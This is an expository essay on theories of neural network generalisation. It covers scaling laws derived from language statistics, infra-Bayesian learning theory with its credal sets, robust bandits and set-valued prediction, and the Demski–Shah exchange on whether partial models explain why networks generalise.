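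A newer theory replaces such guesses with measurements. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how quickly a language model's test loss falls as its training data grow. They use two properties of text:

- The correlation between two tokens that are n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ).

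With P training tokens, random errors in the measured correlations are about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it makes good use of the text within that distance, its remaining excess loss comes mainly from the more distant text it cannot yet use, and falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β were 1, a model trained on 100 times as much data could use context 10 times as long. The measured γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, so the excess loss would fall by about 53% in this example. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265.

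They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on both collections, and report that the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The theory also predicts that learning curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by the same two exponents, and they approximately did. This is much stronger evidence than the estimate for CIFAR-10, because the researchers did not fit the exponents to the learning curves. The work also makes progress on a problem that Simon and colleagues list as open, although only for fairly small models and two collections of text.

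The prediction depends partly on training, since the researchers estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. It also gives the rate at which the loss falls, but not how large the loss will be. Above all, it assumes that a model quickly learns to use nearby text once the correlations are detectable. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect this to be false for shallow networks and kernel methods. Ren and colleagues' proof supports a similar assumption for random hierarchies, but only experiments support it for real text.

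## Does infra-Bayesian learning theory supply the missing assumption?

Random hierarchies and staircase functions specify the whole rule that produces the labels, and real data probably don't exactly fit any such specification. Infra-Bayesian learning theory is meant for learners that cannot describe the world completely. Its hypotheses are partial models, which constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open.

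Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, and Alexander Appel published the first accounts of the theory in 2020. They were working on AI alignment, not trying to explain neural networks. But Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested that partial models might be the kind of assumption about the real world that Shah found missing from learning theory.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

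Bayesian learning works well if one of the learner's hypotheses is true. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) warns that if none is true, the learner can become confident in a false one. For example, a forecaster might assume that it rains on either 30% or 70% of days, but the true figure is 51%. After 1,000 days, 510 of them wet, the forecaster favours the 70% hypothesis by more than 20 million to one.

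More hypotheses would help this forecaster, but they may not help a learner whose world contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice adopts such a strategy, all of Bob's hypotheses about her are false. Finding a natural class that avoids this problem is still an open question.

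The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which does not require any hypothesis to be true. It is often computationally hard even when the learner only predicts labels. Kosoy and Pathak point out that when the learner chooses actions, agnostic learning can be impossible with any realistic amount of data.

### Credal sets and worst-case value

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates why with an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Whichever colour they bet on, people usually pay less for a bet that pays $100 on this urn than for the same bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour. No single probability of drawing red can explain this, because the chances of red and black add up to 1, so the two bets should be worth $100 together. But someone who knows only that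 the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, will value each at $40.

A credal set is a closed convex set of distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. One example is the set of all distributions that give red a chance between 40% and 60%. Requiring convexity does not restrict the theory, because adding mixtures to a set never changes its worst case.

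Kosoy and Pathak study learning with credal sets in a repeated game called a robust bandit. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set h(x) to every action x. An adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from this class and keeps it secret. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an action x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set h*(x).
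3. The learner sees an outcome y, drawn at random from that distribution.
4. The learner receives a reward r(x, y).

The adversary need not be a real opponent. It stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, such as the weather or other people's decisions.

The worst-case value of an action is the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows:

v(x) = min over P in h*(x) of E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from P

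V* is the largest worst-case value of any action, so it is the most that somebody who knew h* could guarantee in each round. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R = T × V* − (expected total reward)

A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average reward eventually comes close to V* or exceeds it.

### An example with two actions

Suppose the true hypothesis specifies only that action A's mean reward is between 0.6 and 1 and action B's is between 0.2 and 0.9. Their worst-case values are 0.6 and 0.2, so V* is 0.6 and a learner that knows the hypothesis should play A. The table shows three things the adversary might do over 1,000 rounds.

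| Mean of A | Mean of B | Total from always playing A | Regret | Total from always playing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 600 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 600 | 0 | 900 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1,000 | −400 | 900 |

In the second row, the learner has no regret although B would have earned 300 more. That loss would count as regret under an ordinary definition, but not under the infra-Bayesian one, because the hypothesis did not guarantee that B would earn so much.

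We can make this a learning problem by adding a second hypothesis with the two ranges swapped. V* is 0.6 under both, but the learner doesn't know which action guarantees it. If each reward is between 0 and 1, one good strategy is to play A until the total reward falls 50 below 0.6 times the number of rounds, then switch to B permanently. If the first hypothesis is true, the learner switches through bad luck less than 1% of the time. If the second is true, it loses about 50 before switching and, on average, nothing more afterwards.

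The learner may never discover which hypothesis is true. If A keeps yielding 0.8, both hypotheses remain possible, but the learner is already getting more than 0.6 per round. With 100 times as many rounds, chance fluctuations in the total are about 10 times as large, so the learner should wait until it is 500 behind before switching. Its regret grows like √T, so regret per round shrinks from about 0.05 to 0.005.

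Kosoy and Pathak note that existing algorithms achieve regret of order √T when the number of actions is finite. Problems with infinitely many actions are harder, and Kosoy warns that hypotheses that only put limits on the mean reward, as in this example, often have poor regret bounds. Her main results therefore concern hypotheses that impose equations on the average outcome, where the outcome can contain more information than the reward.

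### Learning to set traffic lights

Kosoy illustrates these hypotheses with a small city. Two roads leave a residential area, one for the beach and one for the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but how they divide them between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights in ways nobody can predict. Traffic on the third road also has a fixed average. A hypothesis consists of these two averages. The learner chooses how long each light stays red or green.

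The learner can choose well even with a hypothesis that leaves so much unspecified. Suppose the averages are 0.8 for leisure trips and 0.05 for the third road, in suitable units. Under Kosoy's formula for waiting time, if all the lights change every minute, the total wait is 0.225 however the residents divide their trips. If both leisure roads get two minutes of green and one of red, the wait falls to 0.20. Favouring only the beach road in this way can raise it to 0.246, because everybody might go to the cinema. The learner should therefore favour both leisure roads, and it needs to learn only the two averages to work this out.

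Standard bandit theories do not cover this problem. The residents' behaviour has no fixed distribution, and it may change abruptly when a light becomes slightly longer, so the reward need not vary smoothly with the action. But Kosoy proved that a learner can achieve regret of order √N over N rounds, ignoring logarithms. Her theorem requires that the equations be linear in the average outcome and in the unknown parameters. The bound is of order

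R × D² × E^(5/6) × √N / S

where D is the number of parameters, E is the number of equations, and R depends on how the equations are scaled. S measures how sharply the equations cut across the boundary of the possible outcomes. If S is small, a slight error in the equations can greatly change the worst case. The number of actions does not appear in the bound and can be infinite.

The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that are still plausible and acts on the one with the highest worst-case value. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome lets it shorten the list substantially. If its optimism is justified, it earns a high reward; otherwise, it soon rules out some hypotheses.

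For problems with finitely many outcomes, Kosoy also gives a bound with nearly all its constants stated explicitly. With two outcomes, two parameters, one equation and the best possible values of R and S, this bound drops below the largest possible regret only after tens of millions of rounds. So the theorem establishes how quickly regret grows, but it is of little use for predicting how well a learner does in practice.

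Kosoy hoped to extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which actions also change the state of the world. She and Appel did so in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). According to Kosoy and Pathak, the paper proves regret bounds for a general kind of decision problem that includes robust linear bandits and reinforcement learning with finitely many states. It does not address how much computation the learner needs.

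### Which partial models can a computer learn?

Kosoy and Pathak found a case in which the computation is manageable. The possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball (the inside of a sphere, in any number of dimensions). The reward is linear, and each hypothesis says that the average outcome y after action x satisfies

Cy + Bx + d = 0

for some unknown matrices B and C and an unknown vector d. They also require the solutions to cut across the boundary of the outcome ball at more than some minimum angle, much as S does in Kosoy's bound.

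Their simplest algorithm plays one action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It maintains an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of actions and average outcomes it treats as possible. If a new combination lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so this can happen only about ln n times.

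A block that enlarges the ellipsoid may cost up to about n in regret. In every other block, the average outcome was one that the algorithm already considered possible, so the reward is about as good as expected. Such a block costs only about √n, because of random error in the average. There are at most T/n of these blocks, and the total regret is about

n ln n + T/√n

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds, and the regret is of order 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

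A better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough. This lowers the regret to order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, and no learner can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, found this improvement after they gave it their notes.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for many other problems believed to have none. This happens if the set of outcomes is a simplex (all probability distributions over a finite set) or if the set of actions is a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, even a learner that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy once the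 hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

The result for a simplex is relevant to classification, because a distribution over ten labels is a point in a simplex. Hardness results concern the worst problems in a family, so this one does not show that learning to label photographs is hard. But as with parity for neural networks, a learner may be unable to find or use a good hypothesis even when one exists.

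### Experiments with small agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their first test of worst-case reasoning resembles the two-action example above. One action gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second action, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The researchers say this test does not show any meaningful learning.

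A better test has two actions that give a reward 70% and 30% of the time, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the action that gives a reward more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst without assigning any probability, even zero, to the world being risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Catastrophe rates and regrets are for whole runs, and regret here is measured against the best policy for the actual world.

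| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that badly underestimated the risk, and no better than one that judged it correctly. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its caution lost it a lot of reward. A regret of 39.6 equals the reward an agent loses by choosing the less rewarding action 99 times in a safe world.

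Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and all the payoffs from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

These experiments show that a computer can carry out infra-Bayesian updates in small problems. The agents choose among a few actions in a world whose state doesn't change, and they consider only a few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that larger hypothesis classes and function approximation, which would include neural networks, remain open problems.

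### Predicting a set of labels

Image classification is closer to another part of the theory. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies hypotheses that assign each input a set of permitted labels without giving their probabilities. For example, the laws of physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but they do not determine what the driver will do. The rules of a programming language also permit only certain symbols after a given piece of code.

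The learner also predicts a set of labels. Its prediction α for an input x is correct if it contains the label y that actually occurs and includes nothing the true hypothesis h* forbids:

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The first condition prevents overconfidence, and the second prevents the learner from hedging by predicting every label. The learner observes only the label that occurs, so its data may never show that it violated the second condition.

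Kosoy proved that with finitely many labels, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds must either stay below a fixed limit, grow like √N (up to logarithmic factors), or grow in proportion to N. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis permits one label, only the first and last are possible.

One of her examples shows where √N comes from. The inputs are whole numbers, and each can be labelled 0 or 1, except for one number, unknown to the learner, that can only be labelled 1. If the learner has seen a number many times, always with the label 1, it cannot determine whether that number is the exception or 0 just hasn't come up yet.

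Over N = 10,000 rounds, the learner can predict both labels for a number until it has appeared 100 times with only the label 1, then predict 1 alone until a 0 appears. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the exceptional number by predicting too much. It can also make one mistake on each ordinary number that it wrongly takes for the exception, but at most 100 numbers can appear 100 times each. It therefore makes at most 200 mistakes in total, or 2√N.

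These results assume that the true hypothesis belongs to the learner's class. That hypothesis may allow many labels, but they must include every label that occurs. Kosoy leaves two extensions for future work: classes that contain no true hypothesis, and offline learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed sample, as image classifiers do. Kosoy and Pathak describe a related supervised framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, in which each hypothesis also gives a set of labels but the learner guesses a single one. The framework compares this learner with one that knows the true hypothesis but not which permitted label will occur.

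### Demski's answer to Shah

When Demski first recommended the theory, Shah replied that it did not seem to make an interesting assumption about reality. Demski agreed that it is not meant to identify the regularity that neural networks exploit. He thought it addresses the more general question of which regularities a learner can realistically assume. His answer was that useful partial models exist, even if no usable model describes reality completely. He thought it at least plausible that neural networks work well for related reasons.

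Shah asked whether this assumption rules anything out. A partial model can leave almost everything open, so perhaps every world has one. He did not think the theory's results depended on whether a model was useful.

Demski first offered a contrived counterexample, a world that checks what an infra-Bayesian learner expects and then does the opposite. His main argument starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. This may resemble how physicists look for fundamental laws, but those laws take far too much computation to predict everyday events. People and neural networks use models that are fast and much smaller than the universe. Such models work because simple low-level rules often produce simple large-scale behaviour. We might instead have lived in a universe where predicting anything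 well required simulating every particle. (Demski was not sure that such a universe is logically possible, since it is hard to imagine one that contains computers but no large-scale patterns.)

He also defined a useful partial model more precisely, as one that guarantees a learner a worthwhile reward. If such a model is true, an infra-Bayesian learner will eventually do at least that well.

This persuaded Shah. He restated the assumption as saying that some partial model describes the real world well enough for us to prove a non-vacuous regret bound, and called it reasonable. He still thought the work had made little progress on what mattered most to him, making sure that AI systems pursue the right objectives in new situations, but he now thought the theory might eventually help.

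Separately from infra-Bayesian theory, Demski thinks that large networks behave like mixtures of many random sub-models, and that training removes the ones that fit the data badly. This would approximate Bayesian learning, so he would expect it to generalise. Shah found it no less surprising for such a mixture to generalise than for a single huge program to do so, but neither thought the disagreement mattered much.

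### The same guarantee for real and random labels

We can test Demski's assumption on MNIST digits with true or random labels. We infer the argument below from the theory's definitions; it is not a result from Kosoy's papers.

Suppose a learner guesses the label of each new image and receives a reward of 1 when it is right. One partial model permits any label for any image. This model is true of both the real digits and the randomly labelled ones, but under it the learner can guarantee only a 10% success rate, by guessing at random. Under a second model, each image has the same label as its nearest neighbour among the earlier images with a probability of at least 0.95. If this is true of the real digits, the learner can guarantee a 95% success rate by copying the neighbour's label. The second model is false for random labels, because neighbours agree only one time in ten.

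A learner with low regret on a class that contains both models will approach 95% accuracy or better on the real digits and 10% on the random ones. Its regret bound depends on the class and the number of rounds, so it is the same in both cases and, by Shah's argument, cannot explain the difference. The difference is in V*, which is at least 0.95 for the real labels and 0.1 for the random ones. The theorems limit how far a learner falls short of V*, but they take V* as given.

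The same thing happens when the learner predicts sets of labels. Suppose one hypothesis permits all ten labels for every image and another permits only the correct digit. The learner can follow the second hypothesis until a label contradicts it, then predict all ten labels for every later image. It makes at most one mistake, whether the labels are true or random. But its predictions are informative only when the labels are true, because with random labels it soon starts predicting all ten, which always counts as correct.

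Shah's version of the assumption distinguishes the two datasets if we count a guarantee no better than chance as vacuous, but it is too easy to satisfy. The small Inception network classified about 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so "Inception's answer is right at least 85% of the time" is almost certainly a true partial model, and it guarantees 85% accuracy to anyone who copies Inception's answers. Whenever a network generalises, a useful partial model exists, so the existence of such a model cannot explain why the network generalises unless we can describe the model without mentioning the network's success.

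Demski's argument about large-scale patterns suggests a stronger assumption, that the useful models are also small and fast. This assumption rules out a universe where prediction requires simulating every particle, but not sparse parity, whose rule is small and fast but very hard for gradient descent to find.

Infra-Bayesian theory was also motivated by a different problem. Kosoy's learners have too few hypotheses to describe the world, while Zhang and colleagues found that an overparameterised network can fit any labels. Ordinary classifiers are already partial models in one sense, since they predict labels without describing how the photographs were produced, and the classical bounds for independent examples allow for this. Credal sets matter more when the relation between inputs and labels changes unpredictably, which does not happen in a benchmark like CIFAR-10.

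### From partial models to trained networks

Someone would have to specify a class of partial models for photographs or text before Demski's suggestion could explain generalisation. The nearest-neighbour model is a simple candidate, but it cannot explain why some networks do better than others on the same data.

Researchers would then have to show that real data satisfy some model in the class with a V* well above chance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues did something similar for text, without using infra-Bayesian theory. They measured two properties that leave nearly everything about a text unspecified, and these were enough to predict how quickly test loss falls.

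The last requirement is a theorem that connects the class to trained networks. Kosoy's algorithms explicitly track which hypotheses are still plausible and act on the most optimistic one. Gradient descent does neither, so the regret bounds for those algorithms do not apply to it. The theorem would have to show that a network trained by gradient descent achieves nearly the performance guaranteed by the best true model in the class. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang's theorem about SGD and smaller, smooth networks has roughly this form, but it compares SGD with complete functions, which give one answer for every input, and it does not show that any such network does well on real photographs.
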